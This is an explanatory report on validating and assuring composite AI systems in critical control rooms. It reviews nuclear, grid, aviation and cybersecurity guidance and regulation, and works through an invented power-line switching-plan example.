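# Safety of composite AI systems in critical control rooms: validating and assuring causal, predictive, generative and symbolic components together

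## What composite AI systems are and where control rooms use them

A composite AI system combines two or more kinds of model that pass results to one another to do one job. In a power-grid control room, one model might forecast the flow on a line, another might trace the cause of a coming overload, a language model might draft a plan to relieve it, and a program of fixed rules and equations might check the plan. Developers are building such systems for power grids, nuclear plants, air traffic control and factories, but most are still prototypes. Composite systems are hard to assure because the whole system can mislead the operator even when every part meets its specification.

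### What a control room does

The staff of a control room monitor a physical process through instruments, diagnose what is happening when a reading looks wrong, decide on a response and act. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses nearly the same division when it estimates how likely operators are to fail at a task. Its *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* models a human action with five functions: detection, understanding, decisionmaking, action execution and coordination between teams. An NRC literature review that applied research on human cognition to nuclear plant operations produced a very similar list. An AI tool can support any of these functions, and the evidence it needs depends on which one. For example, a tool that helps staff notice a drifting temperature needs much less evidence behind it than one that recommends closing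 a valve.

Control room operators can have very little time to act. On 28 April 2025, the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds and more than 50 million people lost electricity, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. In the timeline from EPRI (2025), a research institute for the electricity industry, generators totalling 2.2 gigawatts disconnected in southern Spain between 12:32:57 and 12:33:17. Over the next four seconds, the grid's frequency fell from its normal 50 hertz to 48, and at 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France disconnected too. Both countries lost their entire load, 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. Restoration took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal, according to Digital Substation.

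Nobody can diagnose a fault and choose a remedy in 24 seconds, but the operators had time to act in the preceding half hour. Power Peak Digest dates the first small oscillations in power, voltage and frequency to about 12:03. The operators responded by cutting exports to France, coupling lines in southern Spain and adjusting the direct-current link between the two countries, which inadvertently raised the voltage. The expert panel's final report, published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, found that many interacting factors led to the blackout, including gaps in voltage control and differences in how operators regulate voltage, so it would be unfair to blame it on these steps. Even with a better forecast of the oscillations, the operators would still have needed to know what else their remedy would change.

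### Four kinds of component

A predictive component estimates an unknown or future quantity from patterns in past data. It takes in measurements, weather and the time of day, and outputs a number, ideally with its uncertainty. It is faulty when its errors are larger than its stated uncertainty, or when its estimates are consistently too high or too low. One missed forecast does not make it faulty, because if it gives a 10 percent chance of overload, an overload should still follow about one time in ten.

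A causal component models how deliberately changing one thing affects others, often as a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. It needs data, as well as assumptions about which arrows can exist. It produces a ranked list of likely causes or an estimate of what an action would do. Its typical error is a missing or reversed arrow, and a model with such an error can still make excellent predictions. For example, a high-temperature alarm on a transformer predicts damage quite well, but silencing the alarm does not cool the transformer.

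Generative components, today usually large language models, produce text, plans or code. Their input is also text, such as an operator's question, retrieved documents or the output of other components. Many different answers may be acceptable, so the output can seldom be checked against a single correct one. It may contain a false statement, omit a step from a plan or refer to a breaker that does not exist. A summary may also be accurate line by line but omit an important caveat, and none of these errors makes the text read less well.

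A symbolic component, such as a rule engine, planner or physics solver, applies explicit rules, logic or equations. It takes in facts in a fixed format and produces a verdict or solution that anyone can usually reproduce from the same inputs. Its failures usually come from missing rules or outdated facts rather than arithmetic errors. For example, if its data show an open breaker as closed, a solver will compute precise power flows for the wrong grid configuration.

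A composite system can produce a miscalibrated probability, reverse an arrow in a causal graph, omit a caveat or rely on a stale fact. No single accuracy figure can cover all of these errors, which is one reason an overall score is weak evidence of the system's safety.

### Where the term comes from

Gartner, a technology research firm, popularized the term "composite AI". *2 Megatrends Dominate the Gartner Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2020* (Goasduff, 2020) listed it among five new entries in the firm's yearly chart of expectations about AI technologies. BigDATAwire's *Composite AI* (2021) repeated Gartner's definition, "combination of different AI techniques to achieve the best result", and added that the idea itself was not new. Gartner (2021) defined composite AI more specifically as combining "connectionist" approaches such as deep learning, which learn from data, with "symbolic"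 ones such as rule-based reasoning.

Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2024* estimated that composite AI had reached 20 to 50 percent of its target audience and expected it to become the standard way of developing AI systems within two years. These figures cover business software in general and don't indicate adoption in control rooms. The same analysis described running several kinds of model together as "an art much more than a science", which is a concern for anyone who has to approve such a system.

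Software vendors adopted the term and adapted it to suit their products. *What is composite AI?*, by the software company Dynatrace, gives causal, predictive and generative AI as examples, but not symbolic AI. That would be a strange omission in a control room, where the rule engine or solver is often the part that can stop a bad action.

"Hybrid AI" is for most purposes a synonym for "composite AI". "Neuro-symbolic AI" is narrower: it combines machine learning, typically neural networks, with symbolic systems, and Gartner classes it as a form of composite AI. A forecasting model that passes its output to a language model is composite but not neuro-symbolic. Research on neuro-symbolic AI goes back at least to the 1990s. Some neuro-symbolic designs build the logic into the neural network itself, so assessors have no interface between the parts to inspect.

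### How the parts are joined

An interface is the point where one component's output becomes the input of another component or of an operator. Four arrangements of components are common, and the interfaces are in different places in each.

The simplest arrangement is a pipeline, in which each model finishes before the next one starts. Gartner described chaining results from different models as the dominant approach. Youngblood, Dvořák and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Orchestration of Heterogeneous AI Models*, give the example of a food-delivery service in which one model assigns orders to drivers and a planner then works out the details with those assignments fixed. Fixing the assignments makes the planner's problem much smaller, but it also means the planner can't correct a poor assignment.

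In another arrangement, a language model calls other programs as tools. The US government's Argonne National Laboratory has built a nuclear fault-diagnosis tool called PRO-AID that works this way. According to Argonne, the software builds a physics model of the plant from its piping and instrumentation diagram and uses it to calculate quantities that no sensor measures. A reasoning module then infers possible faults from the readings, using a statistical test that allows for uncertainty in the model and the measurements, and lists them in order of probability. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *LLMs and fault diagnosis*, the language model puts the diagnosis in context for the operator. When the operator wants more information, the language model queries a "symbolic engine", a graph of plant knowledge with functions for fetching plant data.

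The physics model and the reasoning module produce the diagnosis, so any mistakes the language model makes in reporting it would not change the diagnosis itself. But Argonne also uses a generative model at the input stage, to convert an image of the piping diagram into the tool's input file. If that model misread a valve, the error would enter the physics model and could affect every later diagnosis.

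In another design, a learned component proposes actions and a symbolic component checks them. Aviation Week's *Thales Bets On Hybrid AI For Future Automation* describes a system of this kind that the French aerospace group Thales built for a surveillance drone. The drone follows a moving car, so nobody can plan its route in advance. Once a second, a neural network on a fast computer of limited reliability receives the current positions and outputs a direction and a radius of curvature. A slower computer, built to safety-critical standards, checks each proposed trajectory against the drone's performance limits and a database of obstacles, and rejects any that conflicts with either. The fast computer also prepares contingency trajectories, which the slower, certified computer stores for ending the flight safely after a failure.

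Baptiste Lefevre of Thales said the integrity of an AI system is below 99 percent, whereas the probability of a catastrophic failure should be one in 10 million or less. The checker has to make up most of the difference, so the safety argument depends almost entirely on the checker and its data. The checker would fail to detect an obstacle that was missing from the database.

The last arrangement has a central controller that routes work between models. Youngblood and colleagues at Filuta AI call their version a control node. It combines, filters or transforms incoming data, sets up the downstream models, and uses logic rules to decide when enough answers have come back to continue. The models can run in sequence, in parallel or nested inside one another. They suggest, for example, sending the same prompt to several language models and keeping only the content on which the answers roughly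 agree, to filter out invented information.

They also specify that a control node "should never permanently halt processing". That rule is sensible for their commercial applications, such as testing video games. It needs justifying in a control room, where stopping and handing the problem back to the operator may be the safest thing a system can do.

### What is in use and what is still experimental

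The composite tools now in everyday use at nuclear plants search documents. *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that in August 2026, after a six-month pilot, Atomic Canyon offered its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) to the whole US nuclear fleet. One part of NIVA answers plain-language questions from regulatory guides and industry reports. Another finds records of past operating experience by meaning instead of by keyword. The company trained the retrieval models on more than 53 million pages of NRC data. A troubleshooting assistant, which would come closer to diagnosis, was still in development, with a pilot planned for later in the year. NIVA is a minimal composite system, in which one model finds the records and a language model answers from them.

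Atomic Canyon described the launch as a move into "everyday operational use", and Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) presented NIVA as help for plant operators in making decisions and solving problems. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum as saying that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had been offered AI tools that year and most had accepted. But the same article says that the language models of NIVA and of another supplier, Nuclearn, "don't go anywhere near power plant operations", so the word "operational" should be read with care. A wrong answer from such a tool can still do damage if an engineer acts on it, though there is normally time for a colleague or two to check the answer before it affects the reactor.

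Some AI work is moving closer to the control room through simulators. Halldale Group's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reports that Nuclearn and GSE Solutions are integrating AI into simulators for operator training and analysis. PRO-AID, a diagnostic tool, is at a similar stage. Argonne has tried it on a test loop, on data sets from two US nuclear utilities, and in studies where plant operators used a full-scope simulator. These are serious tests, but none is routine use in a live control room.

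A prototype for air traffic control has a clearer path to service. Controllers generally have to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Thales already offers a conventional program that looks for alternative trajectories in the background when a conflict appears, but it lacks the computing power to examine every option and may miss some. Aviation Week describes an experimental version in which a neural network rates the options by a measure such as extra distance, and may suggest a heading or a range of angles. The conventional program then concentrates its search there and gives the controller a validated solution, which the controller can use or reject. If the validation is sound, a bad hint from the network may lead to a worse suggestion or none at all, but not to an unsafe one.

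Thales trained the network on traffic scenarios of 20 to 30 minutes. After 20 million clearances (controllers' instructions to aircraft), it solved 99 percent of the problems and had shortened the average trajectory. "In accuracy, 99% is not enough," said Andrei Purica, the Thales scientist who presented the work. Controllers who tried the AI part found it acceptable, sometimes comparable to a novice and sometimes better. This is encouraging for the network, but how controllers would work with the assembled tool day after day remains an open question. Thales expects such a system might enter service around 2030, after further development and certification.

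Causal diagnosis in factories is at an earlier stage. *CausalTrace* (Shyalika, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) added a causal component to an industrial assistant that already had an anomaly predictor, a production forecaster and a language model answering questions from manuals. The new component learns a causal graph from sensor data. In its linear form the model is x = Bx + ε, where x is the list of sensor variables, ε is noise, and each entry of the matrix B is the direct effect of one variable on another. The total effects are (I − B)⁻¹ = I + B + B² + …, where I is the identity matrix, B² holds the effects that pass through one intermediate variable, and higher powers hold those that pass through more. For each anomaly, the software combines these effects with tolerance ranges set by experts to rank the candidate causes. It also inserts the total effects into the language model's prompt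 so that its explanations follow the graph.

The researchers tested it on about 30 hours of data from a university testbed that assembles and takes apart a prototype rocket, where the faults were missing parts. Its ranking of causes reached a mean average precision of 94 percent over the top three candidates, compared with 44 percent for a ranking by simple correlation. This large difference supports adding causal structure to a diagnostic tool. The paper also claims reliability "for live deployment", but supporting that claim would require tests on faults that nobody had catalogued beforehand and on a plant that changes over time.

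The graph is also less certain than the score suggests. Two discovery methods applied to the same eight variables produced different graphs, one with 20 arrows and the other with 15. The check that the paper calls counterfactual compares recorded periods when a variable was high with periods when it was low. Nobody intervened to change the variable, so a hidden common cause could produce the same agreement.

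### A running example and the basic safety terms

In this invented example, a transmission line is rated at 400 MW. A forecasting model predicts a flow of 395 MW in 30 minutes, with a standard deviation of 10 MW. The rating is half a standard deviation above the forecast, so the chance of exceeding it is about 31 percent if the errors follow a normal distribution. A causal model identifies a maintenance outage on a parallel line as the likely cause, because that line's flow has shifted to this one. A language model drafts a switching plan, a sequence of breakers to open and close that would shift some of the load elsewhere. A rule engine then checks each step against the switching rules, and a power-flow solver computes what every line would carry afterwards. The operator reviews the plan and the results of the checks, then approves or rejects the plan. The system is a pipeline that ends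 with a proposer (the language model) and a checker (the rule engine and solver).

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. One hazard here is a line loaded above its rating while the display shows it below. Nothing has broken yet, but the conductor is heating up, and if protection equipment disconnects the line, its flow will shift to neighbouring lines.

A common-cause failure is one fault that defeats several supposedly separate components or safeguards at once. If the forecaster, the causal model and the solver all use readings from the same faulty meter, their outputs can agree and still be wrong. The filter that compares the answers of several language models could fail in the same way, since models trained on much the same text may well make the same mistake.

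Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use. For example, if a forecaster was trained before a large solar park joined the network, its input data would shift on the first sunny day after the park connected. Such a shift is likely to worsen calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated forecaster gives a 31 percent chance of overload on many occasions, the line exceeds its rating on about 31 percent of them.

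Verification shows that a system meets its specification, and validation shows that it does what its users need in real conditions. A system can pass verification but fail validation. For example, the solver may reproduce every reference case exactly and the rule engine may apply every written rule, but the system is still of little use if the checked plan reaches the operator 25 minutes into the 30-minute window.

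A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It applies only to that use. A safety case for software that drafts switching plans for an operator to approve would not cover the same software, unchanged, if it were allowed to operate the breakers.

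## What regulators and standards ask of AI in a control room

No single standard covers a control-room system that combines a forecaster, a causal model, a language model and a rule engine. Anyone assuring such a system must gather the rules from documents about control rooms, safety software, cybersecurity and machine learning. Most of these documents are voluntary, and few were written with a mixture of models in mind.

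### How three nuclear regulators expect a company to find its rules

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) give an example in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) of a company that wants to install an AI system in a reactor control room to help operators make decisions. No standard deals specifically with such a system. A regulator could still reasonably expect the company to identify the closest standards, regulations and guidance, then carry out a gap analysis to find where they can't apply because of something peculiar to the AI. The company then mitigates the remaining risk with either an AI-based technique that gives some confidence in how the AI could fail or a conventional system that existing standards cover fully.

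The annex to the paper lists documents to start from. Those for control rooms include the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standards on analysing and assigning functions (IEC 61839) and on verifying and validating the room's design (IEC 61771), as well as the NRC's guidelines for reviewing operator interfaces. Other entries cover safety software, hardware, cybersecurity and ranking functions by their importance to safety. Most of the documents are for the nuclear industry, but the method would work just as well for a power grid.

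A software standard might require engineers to trace every part of a program to a written requirement. In the invented system that drafts switching plans for an overloaded line, they could do this for the rule engine but not for the forecaster or the language model, whose behaviour comes from training data. One possible mitigation is to require every plan to pass checks by the rule engine and the power-flow solver before it reaches the operator. This is only a partial solution, because neither check would detect a missing warning that the operator needed.

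The regulators define AI as technologies that learn from data or experience. By this definition, hand-written rules and equations are ordinary software, so existing standards apply to them in full. This helps when assuring a composite system, because its safety argument often depends on those rules and equations. The whole system still counts as an AI system because at least one of its components is AI.

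### Sorting systems by consequence and autonomy

The three regulators divide AI systems into four regions, according to how much a failure would matter and how much the AI does on its own.

| | AI informs or assists a person | AI decides or acts, with a person supervising at most |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region three, such as a tool that helps engineers design or maintain safety systems | Region four, such as AI-optimised control and protection algorithms |
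| **Failure has little or no effect on safety or security** | Region one, with the most freedom in deployment | Region two, with less time for people to step in |

The main difference between regions three and four is whether people have time to check the AI's output. People can verify an advisory tool's output before acting on it, although an unnoticed error could still do serious damage. When the system itself acts, a person might be able to verify its output, but not within a reasonable time. Safety then depends on the AI working properly, or on sturdier systems that limit the damage when it doesn't.

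It would be safer to classify a system by the time its users have in the worst credible case than by whether it has an "approve" button. The switching-plan system appears advisory because the operator has 30 minutes and must approve the plan. But if the checked plan arrives with five minutes left, the operator can hardly verify it, and the system has moved towards region four with no change to its software.

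A tool that seems low-consequence can also end up in the wrong region. In one of the regulators' examples, an AI system that nobody would have called safety equipment analyses maintenance data for a nuclear plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, each trip can shut down the reactor, and the reactor's protection systems have to work more often than they should.

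Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), which the safety consultancy wrote for ONR, extends the scheme by considering whether anyone would detect the failure. If a failure would have a minor effect on safety functions, Adelard rates the risk as low when monitors or people would easily detect it and medium when they would not. If the effect would be significant, the risk is medium when the failure is easily detected and high when it is not. Outputs that are "plausible but wrong" count as undetectable. This distinction is useful for composite systems, because a language model's errors are often plausible, while a solver's failure to converge is obvious. Adelard generally rates advisory systems as low risk, but warns that one could pose a high risk if it misled operators about a critical decision.

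Neither scheme gives a numerical estimate of risk. The three regulators make no claim about how to quantify it, and Adelard leaves out the frequency of failures because it may be hard to determine.

### Simplicity, boundaries and modules

The regulators' first piece of design advice is to prefer the simplest technology that will do the job, because engineers can analyse its failures and fewer remain unknown. AI may be the wrong choice if it complicates a straightforward system. If a company does use AI, the regulators suggest pairing it with the simplest possible technology to prevent unknown failures from causing harm. For the switching-plan system, an assessor might ask why a language model drafts the plan if a conventional planner could search the permitted switching sequences. The developer may have a good reason, such as the need to read free-text maintenance notes, but should have to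 give it.

They advise setting boundaries by having conventional systems limit the AI's inputs and outputs. If every output within the allowed range is safe, trust can rest on the overall architecture rather than on the AI component. They also recommend isolating the AI so that it can't interfere with other systems, and using several independent layers of defence so that safety never depends on a single one.

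Modular design divides a system into smaller parts, each with a defined function. The regulators expect this to help engineers trace faults and keep an error within one module. That seems optimistic for a pipeline, in which each module works from the previous module's output. An error stays within one module only if a check at the interface can reject the bad value. For example, if the forecaster predicts 375 MW when it should predict 395, the pipeline may never run the causal model and the language model on the overload.

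Reusing a module can also cause problems. The regulators give the example of a camera system that a plant developed to detect fires in an auxiliary building and now wants to use in a room with safety equipment. The new room may have conditions that the developers never trained or tested the system on. The same concern applies to a general-purpose language model that a utility buys and connects to its grid data.

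All this advice about architecture follows from an admission by the CNSC, ONR and NRC that nobody yet has a way to calculate how likely an AI component is to fail. A developer can count errors on a test set, but the count predicts failures in service only if the test set resembles the conditions the system will meet. The regulators conclude that testing alone can't give significant assurance for most AI systems, and that integrity may have to come from the architecture around the AI. They wrote this in September 2024, and the large improvements in AI since then haven't solved the measurement problem. In March 2026 Adelard still considered it very difficult to estimate how likely an algorithm is to fail on data unlike its training data.

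The paper is detailed but has no legal force. Its disclaimer states that it represents neither requirements nor guidance, and if one of the three regulators accepted an AI system, the others would not have to accept a similar one. A company can use the paper to anticipate a regulator's questions, but can't claim to comply with it.

### The NRC's search for gaps in its own rules

In October 2024, the US NRC published a gap analysis of its own rules by the Southwest Research Institute. According to the NRC, the analysis covered its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways of meeting the regulations. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the institute asked whether AI could be used within each guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow AI, and whether it gave reviewers adequate help in evaluating AI. The institute found potential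 gaps in 71 guides.

Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* lists eight categories of gap: implied manual actions; special computations; testing before and at start-up; habitability under autonomous operation; periodic testing, surveillance and reporting; software; radiation safety support; and miscellaneous topics, mainly training and human factors. Most affect control rooms in some way.

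Implied manual actions are tasks that a guide assumes a human will perform. For example, if a guide describes how an operator confirms a valve's position, an AI system that did this alone would conflict with the wording. An advisory system avoids this conflict because the operator still acts, but it is less clear whether an operator who approves the system's plan after a ten-second glance meets the guide's intent. Guides on periodic testing and surveillance, the largest category, contain similar assumptions about routine checks.

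The institute found the guidance generally insufficient for evaluating special computations, which are calculations that AI could perform or support. The regulations usually leave the method open, but they require physics-based models with particular attributes for emergency core cooling and the fracture toughness of materials. A forecaster trained only on data could not replace those models. In a composite system, a physics solver could do the regulated calculation while the learned components did other work.

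In the training category, a plant where AI takes over some controls has to decide whether to keep training operators on them and whether the system needs a switch for handing control back. Guides on habitability, which deal with keeping the control room's air breathable and its radiation low, would need rethinking only if nobody worked there. The existing guides on safety software were adequate but might need a supplement. The institute also recommended that fail-safe designs detect input unlike the training data, recognise anomalous outputs and stop errors from propagating. That last recommendation applies directly to interfaces between models, although the assessment was about AI in general.

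The NRC concludes that its framework is "generally sufficient" to accommodate AI. That is fair as a statement about whether the rules permit AI, but it doesn't help an applicant judge how much evidence is enough. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, acknowledged that without guidance both applicants and reviewers have difficulty judging whether an application is complete. The NRC working group considered nine options and preferred new guidance, such as a desk guide for staff, interim staff guidance or a universal regulatory guide on AI. Its least preferred options were revising the guides one by one, relying on industry standards, changing nothing and making new regulations.

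The assessment may also become outdated quickly. Patel (2026) reports in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* that the NRC proposed a 553-page package of changes to reactor licensing in July 2026. An assessor should therefore check each guide against the rules in force at the time of the application.

### What the regulators have done since

*What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes the NRC's rehearsal of such a review. Argonne National Laboratory prepared a mock safety submission for PRO-AID, its fault-diagnosis tool, applied to the system that purifies liquid sodium at a test facility, and Sandia National Laboratories evaluated it. The tool pairs a physics model with a reasoning module, so the reviewers had to assess more than one kind of model.

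Their questions are a good guide to what a developer should prepare. They asked how the team had verified the physics-based components, set the initial probabilities of faults, and checked that the uncertainty estimates were calibrated. They also asked what happened to the results when a faulty sensor was removed, when operators would need to recalibrate the model, and how its output would fit into existing maintenance procedures. Vilim and colleagues concluded that the best-performing AI model might not make the safest system. They did not derive the accuracy an AI component needs from its effect on the safety of the whole system, an important task they left for later. Until someone does, a reviewer has no principled way to call a given accuracy sufficient. The project's report was still a draft in March 2026, according to the agenda in the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence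 Regulatory Applications Workshops*. Neither of the two parts was a language model, so the exercise sets no precedent for one.

Cybersecurity guidance is at an earlier stage. Washington Technology's *NRC seeks research foundation for AI regulation in nuclear plants* (2026) reports that in May the NRC sought a contractor to map the cybersecurity risks of AI in nuclear plants and find gaps in existing guidance.

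According to the NRC's *Artificial Intelligence* page, the agency is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI) in its communications under an executive order of 29 September 2026. Both terms refer to the same technologies, and the new one implies nothing about their ability, so a simple program that predicts pump failures may appear under "SI". Anyone searching for the NRC's rules now has to use both terms.

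The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has chosen to work through trial cases. *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a project in which regulators and nuclear companies examined two uses of machine learning to interpret images. They found no fundamental reason why either use would be incompatible with existing regulation. UK nuclear law mostly sets goals rather than prescribing methods, so a company must show that its risks are "as low as reasonably practicable". This does not rule out a composite system, but the company has to work out what would count as a convincing demonstration. ONR states that the report is not a formal regulatory position, and its conclusions about image classifiers are of little help in assessing a language model in a control room.

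Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), also research for ONR, comes closer to addressing composite systems. It distinguishes symbolic AI from AI that learns from data, and recommends analysing the hazards of the whole system before those of the AI component. ONR also chairs the preparation of a technical document on AI safety and security at the International Atomic Energy Agency.

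The most direct support for combining models comes from an exercise by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, in which regulators, plant operators and technologists examined a mock case for AI that detects anomalies in live plant data. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that they suggested hybrid modelling for high-stakes decisions, with fixed rules or physics models corroborating the AI's output. They also concluded that explaining the AI's output would not be enough when the consequences of failure are high.

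### Where the cybersecurity agencies place each kind of model

Guidance on operational technology, the computers and devices that control physical equipment, applies well beyond nuclear plants. Nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Australia's cyber agency, jointly wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The document covers machine learning, language models and AI agents, and addresses physical safety as well as security.

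The agencies use the Purdue model, a common way of dividing a plant's computers into layers. Levels 0 and 1 contain the sensors, actuators and local controllers. Level 2 contains the systems that supervise one process, including operators' displays, and level 3 supervises the whole site. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. The agencies say that predictive models typically run in levels 0 to 3 and language models in levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant.

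This describes usual practice and is not a prohibition. In the table of risks, under reliability, CISA and its partners are firmer. They write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology, because AI can fabricate plausible but false information. "Almost certainly" stops just short of a complete ban, and the statement covers only making safety decisions, so it does not rule out using a language model to explain an alarm or draft a report. The agencies also accept that AI at level 3 may give operators recommendations.

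Whether the switching-plan system follows this advice depends on who makes the decision in practice. If the rule engine and solver can reject any unsafe plan, and the operator studies their results, the language model only proposes plans. But an operator who reads just the model's summary before pressing "approve" in effect leaves a safety decision to the model, even if the system's diagram shows otherwise. An assessor would need to see how operators use the tool before accepting the developer's description of it.

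The agencies prefer plants to push data out to the AI without giving it a permanent path back in. A forecast for the maintenance department fits this pattern, but a switching plan has to return to the control room within minutes. The utility could create a controlled route for the plan, or run the language model inside the operational network, where such models are not yet typical. It could also have the operator retype the plan, which would avoid the connection but risk typing errors.

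Other recommendations apply to the whole system. CISA advises companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and to set thresholds at which the system reverts to conventional automation or manual operation. It also advises them to list every AI component and everything that relies on it, log inputs and outputs, and give the AI its own identity in the logs so that investigators can distinguish its actions from a person's. Vendors should disclose any AI in their products and let the operator decide when to disable AI features. For a composite system, the list of components may be the most valuable of these measures, because whoever compiles it has to record which components depend on which.

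All of this advice is voluntary. The agencies also note that international AI standards are mostly designed for office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of critical infrastructure.

### Aviation's attempt at a full process

Aviation has gone further than the nuclear sector in working out what evidence a learned component needs. A 2024 concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out detailed objectives and divides applications into three levels: assistance to humans, teaming between humans and AI, and advanced automation. A tool that suggests a heading for a controller to accept or reject would probably count as assistance.

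Learning assurance is a central idea in EASA's approach. Developers of conventional aviation software gain approval by documenting how each requirement connects to code and tests. For a learned model, EASA replaces parts of that documentation with evidence about the data, the training process and the model's ability to handle new cases. The developer must also define the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the component should work. For the invented forecaster, this might include the temperature range, the season and the amount of solar power on the network.

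In November 2025 EASA moved from a concept paper to a formal proposal on AI trustworthiness, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. The proposal is not binding until EASA adopts a final text. Even then, most of the detail would be "acceptable means of compliance", which a company may replace with another method if it shows that the method meets the same regulation.

The aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been developing a companion process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, on how to build aircraft and ground systems that contain machine learning and get them approved. The standard was still a draft when EASA made its proposal, so an applicant who wants to rely on either text should first agree with the authority on which version applies.

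Neither EASA's guidance nor the process standard yet provides a method for assessing composite systems. EASA's 2023 roadmap includes logic-based and hybrid AI, but the objectives in its concept paper cover only machine learning. The process standard initially covers models that are trained before deployment and then stay fixed. An assessor could use both for the forecaster in the switching-plan system and, to some extent, its connection to the rest of the system, but would need other grounds for trusting the language model.

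### General functional safety

IEC 61508 is the parent standard for electronic safety systems in many industries, including process plants. It starts with a hazard analysis, assigns each safety function one of four safety integrity levels, and sets stricter requirements for hardware and software as the level rises. It is voluntary, but regulators, insurers and contracts often require it. The 2010 edition barely covers machine learning. One of its tables mentions AI, but only for correcting faults, and recommends against that technique at the three highest integrity levels.

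ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report from the International Organization for Standardization and the IEC, fills part of this gap with two classifications. One sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I AI with existing safety standards. Those standards don't fully fit Class II AI, but engineers can identify the properties it needs and ways to achieve them. For Class III AI, they cannot yet do so.

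The other classification concerns use. It distinguishes AI that forms part of a safety function, AI that engineers use only to develop one, AI that can affect the function indirectly, and AI that has no effect on it because the design keeps the two apart. The language model in the switching-plan system fits the third group better than the fourth. Its developer would prefer the fourth, but that would be hard to justify because a misleading summary could influence the operator even if the model had no electronic connection to the breakers. The rule engine and solver would probably belong to class I, and the forecaster to class II if the developer can state and test the properties it needs.

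Splitting a system up this way is helpful, but the report gives no rule for combining the classes. A class I checker might be perfectly reliable and still approve a bad plan if a class II forecaster supplied the wrong load. The report also contains no requirements for companies to meet, because it is only a technical report. ISO and the IEC have been developing a more formal successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440.

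### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 is the only source here that is a binding law written specifically for AI. Its high-risk category includes AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. AI in an EU grid control room could therefore fall within its scope. The Act largely does not apply directly to aviation, because it leaves the detailed requirements to aviation law.

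Whether a system is covered depends largely on the meaning of "safety component". The 2024 text includes components that perform a safety function and those whose failure endangers people or property. Its recitals describe safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people and property, but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. A tool that only schedules maintenance crews would probably not qualify. The switching-plan system helps protect a line from overload, so its developer should expect it to be covered.

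The exemption for systems that perform only a preparatory task and pose no significant risk seems unlikely to apply, even if the developer argues that the language model just prepares a draft. The exemption is not meant for systems that materially influence the outcome of a decision, and the operator may well approve the plan as drafted.

The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout the system's life, govern data quality, keep technical documentation and logs, and give users adequate instructions. They must also design the system so that people can oversee it, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The utility that uses the system must assign competent staff to oversee it and must monitor its operation. For critical infrastructure, the provider normally assesses its own compliance, so the Act demands less independent review than many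 safety engineers might expect.

The Act's duties apply to the AI system as a whole, which suits composite systems. A utility that assembles a system from purchased models and puts it into service under its own name may become the provider and take on all of a provider's duties. Component suppliers generally have to agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs. A program that only executes rules written by people may fall outside the Act's definition of AI, but it would still be part of a covered system when combined with a language model.

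The Act's high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses it lists directly, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already come under EU safety law. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). A control-room project that starts now could easily still be in testing when the duties begin.

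### How the sources compare

Nearly all of these sources call for developers to define the intended use, test the system against it and plan for failure. They differ most in legal force and in how much guidance they give on combined models.

| Source | Binding? | Shared requirements it includes | Where it differs | Mixture of model types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNSC, ONR and NRC | No, and not formal guidance either | Defined use, monitoring, human intervention, independent safeguards | Gap analysis against existing standards; preference for simplicity | Partly: conventional systems limit AI, and modules divide it |
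| NRC gap assessment | No, though the regulations it examined are | Data quality, testing, fail-safe design | Looks for conflicts with existing rules, especially assumed human actions | Barely: notes where rules require physics-based models |
| CISA and partners | No | Testing, monitoring, human in the loop, fallback | Advises against language models for safety decisions | Partly: places model types in plant layers, with no method for assuring them together |
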